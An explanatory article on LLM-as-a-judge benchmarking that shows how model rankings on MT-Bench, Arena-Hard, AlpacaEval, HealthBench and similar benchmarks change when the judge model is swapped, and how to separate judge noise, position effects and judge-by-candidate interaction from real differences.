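# How model rankings change when the language model judge is swapped

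## How language models grade other language models

Researchers compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. When each prompt has one right answer, a short program can do the scoring. But much of what people ask a chatbot is open-ended. A request for a travel post about Hawaii, for example, has many good answers and no answer key. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang et al., 2024), a survey of the field, explains that older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, do badly on such tasks.

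Human grading of open-ended answers is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a language model instead. The model that grades is the judge, and the models whose answers it grades are the candidates. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual name for this method, "LLM-as-a-judge", and was the first systematic study of it, although other groups were trying the same thing at about that time.

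### One prompt, from answer to leaderboard

One prompt in the 2023 study is a request for some norms of business etiquette in Japan. Two candidate models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the small open model Vicuna-13B, each answered with a bulleted list. GPT-3.5's list included dress code and a tip to learn a few Japanese phrases, while Vicuna's had more on how meetings run and on avoiding direct eye contact.

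A program then pastes the question and both answers into a template, under the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and sends the text to the judge, in this case GPT-4. The template includes instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, give a brief explanation, and finish with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. Another program extracts that letter from the reply and stores it.

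GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's answer to Vicuna's, calling it more detailed and better organised. When Zheng and colleagues reversed the order of the answers, GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's, this time calling that one more detailed. Under their rule, a candidate wins only if the judge prefers its answer in both orders, so this prompt counts as a tie. The program repeats this for the remaining prompts, adds up each candidate's results and ranks the candidates by total to produce the leaderboard.

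### The three grading formats

Choosing between two answers, as above, is called pairwise comparison. The task is simple for the judge because it doesn't have to interpret a score such as "7", but the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 190 for 20 candidates. Most pairwise benchmarks therefore compare every candidate with one fixed opponent, called the baseline.

In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, often from 1 to 10. With many candidates, this takes fewer judgments than pairwise comparison, but it can miss small differences between two good answers. Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores would probably shift more than pairwise results if the judge model changed.

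The third format is the rubric, a list of criteria that the judge marks one at a time as met or not met. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, works this way. *MEDIC* (2024), an evaluation of clinical models, reproduces the grading prompt, which asks for an explanation and a true-or-false value for each criterion. Under this prompt, if a criterion requires the answer to warn of stomach side effects from iron tablets "such as" nausea, vomiting and constipation, an answer that mentions only cramps still meets it.

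Each HealthBench criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), an answer's score is the total points of the criteria that the judge marked as met, divided by the maximum possible. These scores are then averaged over conversations. For example, if a conversation has criteria worth 7, 3 and −5 points, an answer that meets only the first and third earns 7 − 5 = 2 of a possible 10 points, or 20%. An answer's score is negative if it loses more points than it earns.

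### From verdicts to a ranking

The simplest summary of pairwise verdicts is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a candidate's answer. Ties usually count as half a win, so a candidate with 60 wins, 10 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 65%. A model compared with itself should have a win rate of 50%.

A win rate depends on the opponent. When candidates have faced different opponents, or when someone wants to know how two candidates would fare against each other, the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each candidate i a single strength, s_i, and sets the probability that i beats j at

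P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Software finds the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, so one strength can be set to any value, such as 0 for the baseline. If candidate A wins 75 of 100 comparisons with the baseline, it has a strength of ln(75/25) = 1.10. Candidate B wins 60 of 100, so its strength is ln(60/40) = 0.41. The difference is 0.69, from which the formula predicts that A would beat B about 67% of the time, even though no judge has compared their answers directly. Leaderboards often multiply strengths by 400/ln 10, about 174, to convert them to points on the Elo scale used in chess. A's lead over B is 120 points on that scale.

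The model simplifies by giving each candidate a single number, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It is still the common way to turn verdicts into a ranking. *OSCAR* (2026), which proposes a correction to the model, notes that the verdicts often come from several judges at once.

Comparing two rankings, or two judges, takes a few more statistics:

- Spearman's correlation measures how closely the positions in one ranking follow the positions in the other. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the exact reverse.
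- Kendall's tau looks at pairs of candidates. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders.
- Cohen's kappa is about single verdicts instead of rankings. It measures how often two judges agree beyond what chance would produce: if they agree on 80% of verdicts and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

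If two judges rank five candidates identically except for swapping two neighbours, they disagree on one of ten pairs. Kendall's tau is then 0.8 and Spearman's correlation is 0.9, even if the swap changes which candidate comes first. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared a Gemini judge with a Claude Sonnet judge on the Arena-Hard benchmark and found a tau of 0.42 to 0.64, so the judges ordered roughly 18% to 29% of candidate pairs differently. Some of the candidate answers had been cut short, and the figures are sensitive to that.

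### Four benchmarks and their default judges

MT-Bench, introduced in a 2023 study, has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up. In one, the model being tested writes a post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 scores each of the two answers from 1 to 10, and the model's final score is the average of all 160 scores.

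AlpacaEval 2 uses 805 instructions and compares each candidate model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. For each instruction, the judge returns a probability that the candidate's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a regression that estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

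Arena-Hard takes its 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and had a language model pick out the demanding ones. The judge writes its own solution first, then rates each pair of answers on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. It sees each pair in both orders, so judging a candidate takes 1,000 verdicts and costs about $20. The final scores come from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these verdicts.

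*Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. OpenAI chose its own GPT-4.1 as the judge, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents software for running such benchmarks with any judge. It lists the original settings of the first three, including the second version of Arena-Hard.

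| Benchmark | Format | Default judge | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Score from 1 to 10 | GPT-4 | None for scores; GPT-3.5 Turbo in the pairwise version |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Pairwise | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | Pairwise, five levels | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | Pairwise, five levels | GPT-4.1 in the software; Gemini 2.5 on the official leaderboard | o3-mini; Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing |
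| HealthBench | Rubric | GPT-4.1 | None |

Nearly every default judge comes from OpenAI. The second Arena-Hard has two default judges, one in the software and one for the official leaderboard, so a researcher who runs the software with its default settings and compares the result with the leaderboard has scores from two different judges. HealthBench results may have a similar mismatch. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* follows the official protocol but names GPT-4 as its grader, not GPT-4.1. This may just be loose naming, but if the grader was GPT-4, the paper's scores and the official ones come from different judges.

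### What has changed since 2023

Researchers first justified using models as judges by showing that they often agreed with people. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on the answers of six candidate models. When neither side called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports a similar result for HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

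In a 2023 study, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% when two models were close in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart. GPT-4 was therefore least reliable at ordering similar models, which is where a leaderboard is most useful, since people already know that some models are much better than others.

Model judges have since spread well beyond chatbot research. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found OpenAI models among the judges in 90 of 134 studies, compared with 35 for Google's models and 27 for Anthropic's. Most of the studies used judges from more than one developer. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), however, 27 of the 49 studies relied on GPT models alone.

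The models used as judges have also changed. GPT-4 was the obvious choice in 2023, and benchmark developers wrote it or a successor into their code. OpenAI can update these models without notice or withdraw them, and Lushtaku and colleagues note that it is retiring GPT-4o, the default judge of a multilingual version of Arena-Hard. When a judge is withdrawn, anyone adding a new candidate to an old leaderboard may have to use a different judge. There are now more replacements to choose from, including open models that researchers can run on their own machines and, in 2026, "decision models" that companies offer specifically to make choices. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests 14 of these as judges.

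### What a changed ranking can mean

Early experiments with changing the judge gave mixed results. Dubois and colleagues graded five models on AlpacaEval with three judges and got the same order each time, although Mistral Large's win rate ranged from 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus as judge to 45.5% with itself as judge. In the Arena-Hard paper, Li and colleagues ranked 20 models with four judges. The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking ranged from 70.5% to 95.2% depending on the judge, so the four judges did not all produce the same order.

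Those judges are now outdated, but studies with newer ones have not settled how much rankings depend on the judge. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, replaced GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.6-sol as the judge of 11 models in a routine check. Absolute scores shifted more than the main ranking did, but a second ranking, based only on the answerable questions, changed more than the main one. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) varied the prompt, the rating scale and the judge across ten reasoning models, and the choice of judge accounted for more of the variation than anything else. A preregistered study from November 2026, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, addressed the question directly.

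Suppose, then, that the candidates' answers stay exactly as they were, a new judge grades them, and the order changes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call the resulting puzzle "evaluator-replacement ambiguity", because several quite different things could have happened:

- The new judge is better. In 2023 GPT-4 had to compare two answers to a sum about book prices, $115 and $295. It worked the sum out as $295 and chose the second answer. The correct total is $280, which GPT-4 found when the researchers asked it the question on its own. A judge that added correctly would have marked both answers wrong.
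- The new judge has different biases. It may favour longer answers, or whichever answer comes first, or its own.
- The new judge uses the scale differently. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing the judge could move leniency by as much as 56.1 percentage points. If every candidate gets the same extra leniency the order survives, but not if the old judge graded half of the leaderboard and the new one the other half.
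- Nothing changed except chance. The noisier judges in *Pinned and Still Unstable* reshuffled their own top places when the researchers ran them again on identical input.
- The software read the verdicts differently. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which two judges debated each answer, the program recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not make out a first-round verdict. A judge with untidy formatting would hand wins to A without having preferred it.

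The new order is worth adopting only if the ranking changed because the new judge is better. Yang and colleagues argue that knowing the judges' accuracy is not enough to tell which of these causes was responsible.

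## Swapping the judge and measuring what moves

A judge swap tests whether a ranking depends on the judge by having a different judge grade the same stored answers, with everything else unchanged. This takes only one more round of grading. The swap shows which parts of the ranking are the same under both judges, but not which judge is right.

### How to run a swap

1. Store each candidate's answers once and reuse them. If the candidates answer again for the new judge, differences between the answers get mixed up with differences between the judges. Check the stored answers for damage too. The cut-off Arena-Hard answers in *Pinned and Still Unstable* came from a limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), and judges may differ in how harshly they mark an unfinished answer.
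2. Keep the grading prompt, the rubric, the order of the answers and the scoring formula. Make sure the software can read both judges' verdicts. In a pilot for the same study, it failed to read about 24% of one judge's free-text verdicts and almost none of the other's. A fixed form for the verdict nearly eliminated the failures.
3. Change the judge, and write down whatever changes with it. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, replaced GPT-4.1 with models from Anthropic and Google, whose connecting code and generation settings also differed. Strictly, those swaps compare whole set-ups.
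4. Drop any prompt that lacks a valid verdict from either judge, so that both rankings rest on the same prompts.
5. Rank the candidates under each judge. Report the rank correlation, the number of reversed pairs and whether the winner changed.

A rank reversal means two candidates change order, and a top-1 flip means a different candidate comes first. With n candidates, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If there are no ties and Kendall's tau between the two judges' rankings is τ, the judges order a share (1 − τ)/2 of those pairs differently. The old judge should also grade the answers a second time, because it may not reproduce its own ranking (see the next section).

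A crossed design, in which several judges grade every candidate on the same prompts, allows a more detailed analysis than a single swap.

### Five models that grade each other

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models each answer the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times. The same five models then graded all the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the average scores, with the highest in each judge's column in bold.

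| Candidate | Qwen judge | Llama judge | GPT judge | Gemini judge | Claude judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | **8.02** | 8.98 | 8.20 | **9.88** | **8.68** | 8.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | **8.67** | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | **9.06** | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | **8.02** | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |
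| Judge's average | 7.96 | 8.79 | 7.55 | 8.99 | 7.79 | 8.22 |

Three different models come first, depending on the judge. Gemini ranks first under the Gemini and Claude judges, Claude under the Llama judge, and GPT under the GPT judge. Under the Qwen judge, Gemini and Qwen have the same score to two decimal places, but Gemini is slightly ahead before rounding.

Gemini and GPT are the clearest example of a ranking that changes with the judge. Gemini leads GPT by 0.11 to 0.19 points under four judges and trails by 0.47 under the GPT judge. With one answer per question, the 95% margins of error on these scores range from 0.06 to 0.16 points. Chance could therefore explain some of Gemini's leads, but it is unlikely to explain the 0.47-point deficit.

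Suppose a leaderboard replaces its Gemini judge. Switching to either the GPT judge or the Claude judge reverses one neighbouring pair, so the correlations are the same. But the GPT judge puts a new model in first place, while the Claude judge only exchanges second and third. The top-1 flip needs its own line in the results because the correlations don't show this difference. Seven of the ten possible swaps between two of these judges change the winner.

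All five judges place Gemini, GPT and Claude above Llama, and every judge except Qwen places Qwen last.

### The three parts of a score

A crossed table like this one lets us split each score into parts. Write y(i, j) for the score that judge j gives candidate i:

y(i, j) = m + c(i) + o(j) + x(i, j)

Here m is the average of the whole table, 8.22. The candidate effect c(i) is how far the candidate's average lies above or below m. The judge offset o(j) is the same for the judge: how much more lenient or severe it is than the judges on average. The Gemini judge has an offset of +0.77 and the GPT judge −0.66. Whatever remains is the judge-by-candidate interaction, x(i, j). For the MT-Bench table the interactions are:

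| Candidate | Qwen judge | Llama judge | GPT judge | Gemini judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.47 | −0.35 | +0.11 | +0.35 | +0.36 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.55 | −0.48 | +0.61 | +0.22 | +0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.04 | +0.23 | +0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.27 | +0.27 | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.15 | +0.69 | −0.38 | −0.74 | −0.71 |

When one judge grades candidates A and B, the difference between their scores is

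y(A, j) − y(B, j) = [c(A) − c(B)] + [x(A, j) − x(B, j)]

The offset has dropped out, so only the interaction can change the order. It does so when the weaker candidate's interaction exceeds the stronger candidate's by more than the gap in their candidate effects. GPT's average is 0.03 below Gemini's, but the GPT judge's interaction is +0.61 for GPT and +0.11 for Gemini. That difference of 0.50 puts GPT 0.47 ahead under the GPT judge.

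The offset matters again when different judges grade different candidates. Every judge in the table scores Gemini above Llama, but if the GPT judge had graded Gemini (8.20) and the Gemini judge had graded Llama (8.58), Llama would appear to be ahead.

Splitting the score also explains why some alarming figures about judges have little bearing on rankings. Zhu and colleagues calculate that when one randomly drawn judge grades one answer per question, the judge accounts for more than 94% of the variance in a candidate's MT-Bench score. But they fit their model to each candidate separately, so their judge term combines offset and interaction. In the table above, about three-fifths of the variance between judges is offset, which cancels when one judge grades every candidate, and the rest is interaction.

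A large interaction doesn't prove that a judge is biased. A judge that favours its own answers will have one, but so will a judge that is the only one to notice a candidate's arithmetic errors. A judge that uses a narrow range of scores will also have negative interactions for strong candidates and positive ones for weak candidates, even if it ranks them in the same order as the other judges. The Qwen judge, for example, scores all five candidates between 7.87 and 8.02, while the Claude judge's scores range from 5.99 to 8.68.

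A study with a single candidate and a fixed opponent can't separate offset from interaction. Yorke compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini with answers from o3-mini on 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Replacing the GPT-4.1 judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by 3.97 points out of 100. Without testing more candidates, we can't tell whether Claude is harder on every challenger to o3-mini, which would preserve a leaderboard's order, or harder on GPT-4.1 mini in particular.

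### How often one judge changes the winner

Many benchmarks use a single judge, so Zhu and colleagues simulated that choice 5,000 times. Each time, they drew one of the five judges at random, used it for all the grades, and compared its winner with the one chosen by the average of all five judges. On MT-Bench, with five grades per question, the single judge picked a different winner in 51% of the draws.

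They repeated the exercise on MindEval, a benchmark of 50 simulated mental-health support conversations, using the same five models as candidates and judges. The figure on this benchmark was 20%.

More grading by the same judge didn't help. The rate on MT-Bench stayed between 49% and 51% as grades per question rose from 5 to 50. The tables suggest this is because the Llama and GPT judges reliably choose a different winner from the group, while the Qwen judge scores two candidates so closely that its choice is nearly a coin toss. On average, about two and a half of the five judges dissent, or 50%. On MindEval, only the Qwen judge dissents, which is one in five.

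The 51% needs careful interpretation because Gemini beats GPT by only 0.03 points on the five-judge average used as the reference, which is close to a tie. Even when all five judges graded every sampled answer, with the total number of grades unchanged, the winner differed from the reference in 27% of draws. Rotating the judges across answers lowered this to 20%. A different set of five judges could also have produced a different reference winner and a different rate.

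### Swaps that left the ranking almost unchanged

In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 800 financial questions that require looking up data with software tools. The overall score averages nine metrics. A program computed three of them, including how often a model repeats the same tool call, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the other six from 1 to 5. The researchers then replaced Claude with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, keeping the same stored answers, prompts, rubrics and settings.

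The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.989 and a Kendall's tau of 0.949, meaning that 2 of 78 pairs of models switched order. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed first. GPT-5.4 overtook Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original judge, for second place, and GPT-5-mini overtook DeepSeek-V3.2 for ninth. Scores changed more than positions. Opus's score for factual correctness, for example, fell from 2.65 to 1.93.

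In the published scores, this ranking seems stable even without the three computed metrics, which no judge can change. Averaging only the six judged metrics puts all 13 models in the same order under both judges. Sonnet stays ahead of GPT-5.4 on that average, but its lead shrinks from 0.17 points to 0.04, so GPT-5.4's better results on the computed metrics put it in second place overall. This is a rough check, because some of the overall scores printed for the DeepSeek judge don't quite match their components.

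Rankings were most stable in the simplest case, where the judge saw the correct answer and only had to decide whether the model's response matched it. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge, each in 12 wordings. The two judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, ranked the models in the same order. The accuracies from the two judges differed by at most 0.2 percentage points for six of the models and by 0.8 for the seventh. The paper also reports rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.95 for the two judges, but these measure how well each judge's rankings agree across the 12 wordings, not how well the judges agree with each other.

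The main ranking in *Omni-Persona* may have changed less than the one based on answerable questions because the judge determines only part of the main score. The benchmark asks 750 questions about people, based on a set of images, recordings and texts. For 391 questions, the material contains the answer and a judge marks the response. The other 359 ask about someone who isn't in the material, so the model should decline, and a program checks for phrases of refusal. About 48% of the main score therefore doesn't depend on the judge.

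The researchers tried both GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro as replacement judges. The main ranking's Spearman correlation with the original was 0.91 with GPT-5.6-sol and 0.89 with Gemini, and the top model stayed the same with both. On the answerable questions alone, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.63, so the fixed half of the score probably steadies the main ranking here, unlike in FinTrace. GPT-5.6-sol agreed with the original judge on 81% to 92% of individual answers, depending on the candidate, which shows that even judges that usually agree can rank candidates rather differently.

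Many verdicts can also change while the total score hardly moves. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, GPT-4.1 mini's score moved by only 0.18 points because changes in both directions nearly cancelled out. Yet the result changed on 38.3% of prompts, 19 percentage points more than when GPT-4.1 graded the same answers again. This does little harm to a comparison of two models, but it matters to anyone who uses the individual verdicts, for example as training data.

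### Swaps that reordered the candidates

Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, collected 11,012 votes from 678 advertising and marketing professionals, who compared pairs of ideas from 16 models for 100 brands. Three model judges (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then compared the same pairs in both orders under three grading prompts.

The Spearman correlation between a judge's ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, depending on the judge, the grading prompt and the type of idea. On short consumer insights, with the same grading prompt, it was 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.14 for Gemini. A different grading prompt lowered GPT-4o's correlation from 0.52 to 0.17 on the same task. Anyone who changes the judge and the prompt together won't know which one changed the ranking.

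Bhat and colleagues conclude that changing the judge often reorders the models. Their published correlations support this only indirectly and don't show how much the judges' rankings differ, because they compare each judge with people, not with the other judges. Two rankings that correlate 0.52 and 0.14 with a third can still correlate as highly as 0.92 with each other. The three judges' rankings did have some similarities, often placing OpenAI's o3 near the top.

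*Pinned and Still Unstable* compares judges directly. On Arena-Hard, its Gemini and Sonnet judges agreed only loosely, but Kendall's tau for other pairs reached 0.87. On AlpacaEval, tau ranged from 0.87 to 0.96. All four judges produced the same broad order and disagreed mostly about models in the middle.

The study also tested 15 orderings that a reader might expect, such as a developer's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in every run with the Gemini judge, but only eight held in every run with every judge. Of the other seven, three failed because different judges ranked different models higher, two because a judge's ordering changed between repeated runs, and two because every judge's ranking contradicted the expected order.

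### What separates stable rankings from unstable ones

| Swap | Candidates | What the judge decides | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | 7 | Whether an answer matches the key | Same order |
| Cao and colleagues | 13 | Six of nine metrics | Spearman 0.989 |
| *Omni-Persona*, main ranking | 11 | About half of the score | Spearman 0.89 and 0.91 |
| *Omni-Persona*, answerable questions | 11 | Whether an answer is correct | Spearman 0.63 and 0.66 |
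| *Pinned and Still Unstable*, AlpacaEval | 10 | Which answer is better | Kendall 0.87 to 0.96 |
| *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Arena-Hard | 10 | Which answer is better | Kendall 0.42 to 0.87 |
| Zhu and colleagues, MindEval | 5 | Quality of a support conversation | Four of five judges agree on the order |
| Zhu and colleagues, MT-Bench | 5 | Quality of an answer | Three different winners |
| Bhat and colleagues | 16 | Which idea is better | Spearman 0.04 to 0.63, with people |

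These studies differ in so many ways that the table can't settle what makes a ranking stable. Four explanations are worth testing against it.

The gap between candidates is the best-supported factor. The algebra above implies that an interaction of a given size will reverse a close pair but not a distant one, and the MT-Bench scores support this. The five judges' individual rankings differ from the average order on eight pairs in total. Five are among Gemini, GPT and Claude, whose averages lie within 0.14 points of each other. In the other three, the Qwen judge ranks its own answers above those of other candidates.

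MindEval used the same candidates and judges, but Claude led by 0.50 points on a five-point scale, and only one judge chose another winner. More than half of that lead came from the Claude judge, though Claude would still have come first without that judge's scores. The comparison between Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval suggests the same pattern. For the Gemini judge, six of nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard were too close to separate statistically, compared with four of nine on AlpacaEval. The shortened Arena-Hard answers may also have added to the disagreement there.

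The Creativity Benchmark has the most closely matched models of all, so the judges had very little basis for agreeing on a ranking. According to the human votes, the best of its 16 models would beat the worst only 61% of the time. If the models were evenly spaced in strength, each would beat the next one down about 51% of the time.

Objective criteria also help, by making the interaction smaller. Some of the ARC-Challenge models were less than one percentage point apart, but they kept their order because the judges had almost nothing to disagree about. The judges in Omni-Persona also had reference answers, but their rankings on the answerable questions still diverged. Matching a free-form description to a reference leaves more room for interpretation than matching a multiple-choice option. Subjective criteria don't always make a ranking unstable, either. MindEval grades qualities such as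 empathy, and its order was steadier than MT-Bench's.

Judge quality explains part of the pattern. Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest of the five judges in Zhu and colleagues' study, departed furthest from the group on both benchmarks. But leaving it out wouldn't settle the MT-Bench ranking, because the other four judges still produce three different winners. Judge quality is also hard to establish in general. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked judges on three tests, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in the top three on all of them.

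Ranking stability shows no clear relationship with the number of candidates. One of the most stable rankings in the table had thirteen candidates, and one of the least stable had five. Larger fields do tend to contain more models with similar scores, however. Yorke placed GPT-4.1 mini on an Arena-Hard leaderboard of 28 models using three identical runs of the same judge. It came 11th, 7th and 11th, and its rank changed because several models were within about two points of it.

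### Why a high correlation can hide a change at the top

The number of candidates has a stronger effect on the correlation itself. If two neighbours swap places and nothing else changes, Spearman's correlation falls by 12/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of candidates. The drop is 0.10 with 5 candidates, 0.005 with 13, and 0.0005 with 28.

The correlation does not depend on where in the ranking two models trade places. FinTrace's 0.989 reflects one swap between second and third place and another between ninth and tenth. It would still be 0.989 if the first swap had been between first and second, which would have given the benchmark a new winner. In a field of 13 models, a new judge could reverse the top three and the correlation would be 0.98. Reversing the top five would still give 0.89, which many papers would report as strong agreement.

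Weaker candidates keep the correlation between judges' rankings high, because almost any judge can tell a frontier model from a small, old one, and each of these easy pairs counts as agreement. Adding a few more weak models to a benchmark would raise the correlation without making the judges agree more about the top models.

Calculating the correlation again for only the leading candidates avoids this problem. On MT-Bench, the Llama and GPT judges have a Spearman correlation of 0.6 over all five candidates, but −1 over the top three (Gemini, GPT and Claude), which they rank in opposite orders. With so few candidates, listing each reversed pair by name, with the size of the gap under each judge, is even clearer.

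## Ruling out noise, answer order, length and wording

Rerunning the same judge can change a ranking, so after a judge swap, only the change beyond that amount can come from the new judge. The order of the answers, their length and formatting, the wording of the grading prompt and the choice of baseline can also change a ranking, and each has its own test.

### How much movement to expect from a repeat

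Suppose that, for one pair of answers, the old judge prefers answer A with probability p and the new judge prefers it with probability q, with no ties. Two runs of the old judge disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the new judge with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each disagrees with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The disagreement rate after a swap is therefore the average of the rates at which the two judges disagree with themselves, plus a term that is zero if they have the same preferences. For example, if the old judge prefers a given answer with probability p = 0.9 and the new judge prefers it with probability q = 0.7, they disagree with themselves 18% and 42% of the time, and with each other 34% of the time. The average of 18% and 42% is 30%, so only 4 points come from a real difference between the judges. Both judges need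 to be rerun, because subtracting only the old judge's 18% would put the difference at 16 points, four times too many.

The same comparison works for a whole ranking, although there is no exact formula. If each judge reverses three pairs of candidates when it grades the same answers again, four reversals after swapping judges are only weak evidence that the judges rank candidates differently.

### What repeated grading has found

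In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) planned to test whether a judge could tell from part of a worked solution whether the final answer would be right. Before collecting data, they set stability thresholds for the judge. The judge did not meet them, so the main study never began. They logged 52,988 request attempts, but the two main results come from 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests.

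In the first test, the judge twice estimated the probability that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct. The median Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.40, against a pass mark of 0.90, although the median change in the probabilities was only 0.007. For about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so their scores were nearly tied and tiny changes reordered them. More grading wouldn't have helped, since none of 500 simulated attempts reached the pass mark, even with up to 748,000 requests.

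The second test used a different format, in which the judge ranked ten candidates. Zhu and Zhang resent 100 requests unchanged the next day and got the same complete ranking 78 times, short of the 99 needed to pass. But the same candidate came first 95 times, and 98.6% of candidate pairs kept their order. Agreement in the same data varies with the measure, so the effects of repeating a request and swapping the judge can only be compared on the same measure.

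In a follow-up, repeats on the same day agreed about as often as repeats on different days (80.5% and 80.0%), so the disagreements weren't due to the judge changing overnight. Models from four providers had similar problems. A likely cause is that providers process many users' requests together, and the batch size slightly changes the rounding in the model's calculations, which can change a close decision. Zhu and Zhang also ran an open model on their own server, with software designed to prevent the problem. Pairs of runs disagreed on 1.3% of rankings when the server was quiet and 10.8% when it was busy.

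These tests used nearly tied arithmetic solutions, an unusually hard case. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested something closer to a chatbot benchmark. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each compared pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict for that question. Each judge gave the same verdict every time on at least eight questions, but on eight others more than 20% of its verdicts differed from its majority verdict. The order of the answers varied between repeats, so these figures include position effects as well as random variation.

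Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting it to zero lowered the rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

If 13.6% of verdicts are minority verdicts, a benchmark with 100 questions would have about 14 of them per run. Many of these cancel out in the win rate. If the questions vary independently, the standard deviation of the win rate from judge noise is at most √(0.136 × 0.864/100), or 3.4 percentage points. With 500 questions it is at most 1.5 points. Noise of this size is small compared with the gap between a strong and a weak model, but it matters when comparing neighbours on a leaderboard.

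Taking the majority of several runs reduces the noise. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%. The 14 most stable questions needed three runs, while the other 15 needed more than 50. It therefore makes sense to run every question a few times and then concentrate on the unstable ones.

### Showing the answers in both orders

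A position effect is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. The usual remedy is to have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders, then average the two verdicts or count a conflict as a tie.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) mainly examined whether judges favour models from their own family, and found that its judges did. The judges and candidates came from the same four families of open models. The judges compared answers to 194 prompts in both orders and chose the first answer in 77.8% of their 9,312 verdicts. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs across the panel. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma 2, 53.4% for Yi 1.5, 47.3% for Llama 3.1 and 42.1% for Qwen 2.5.

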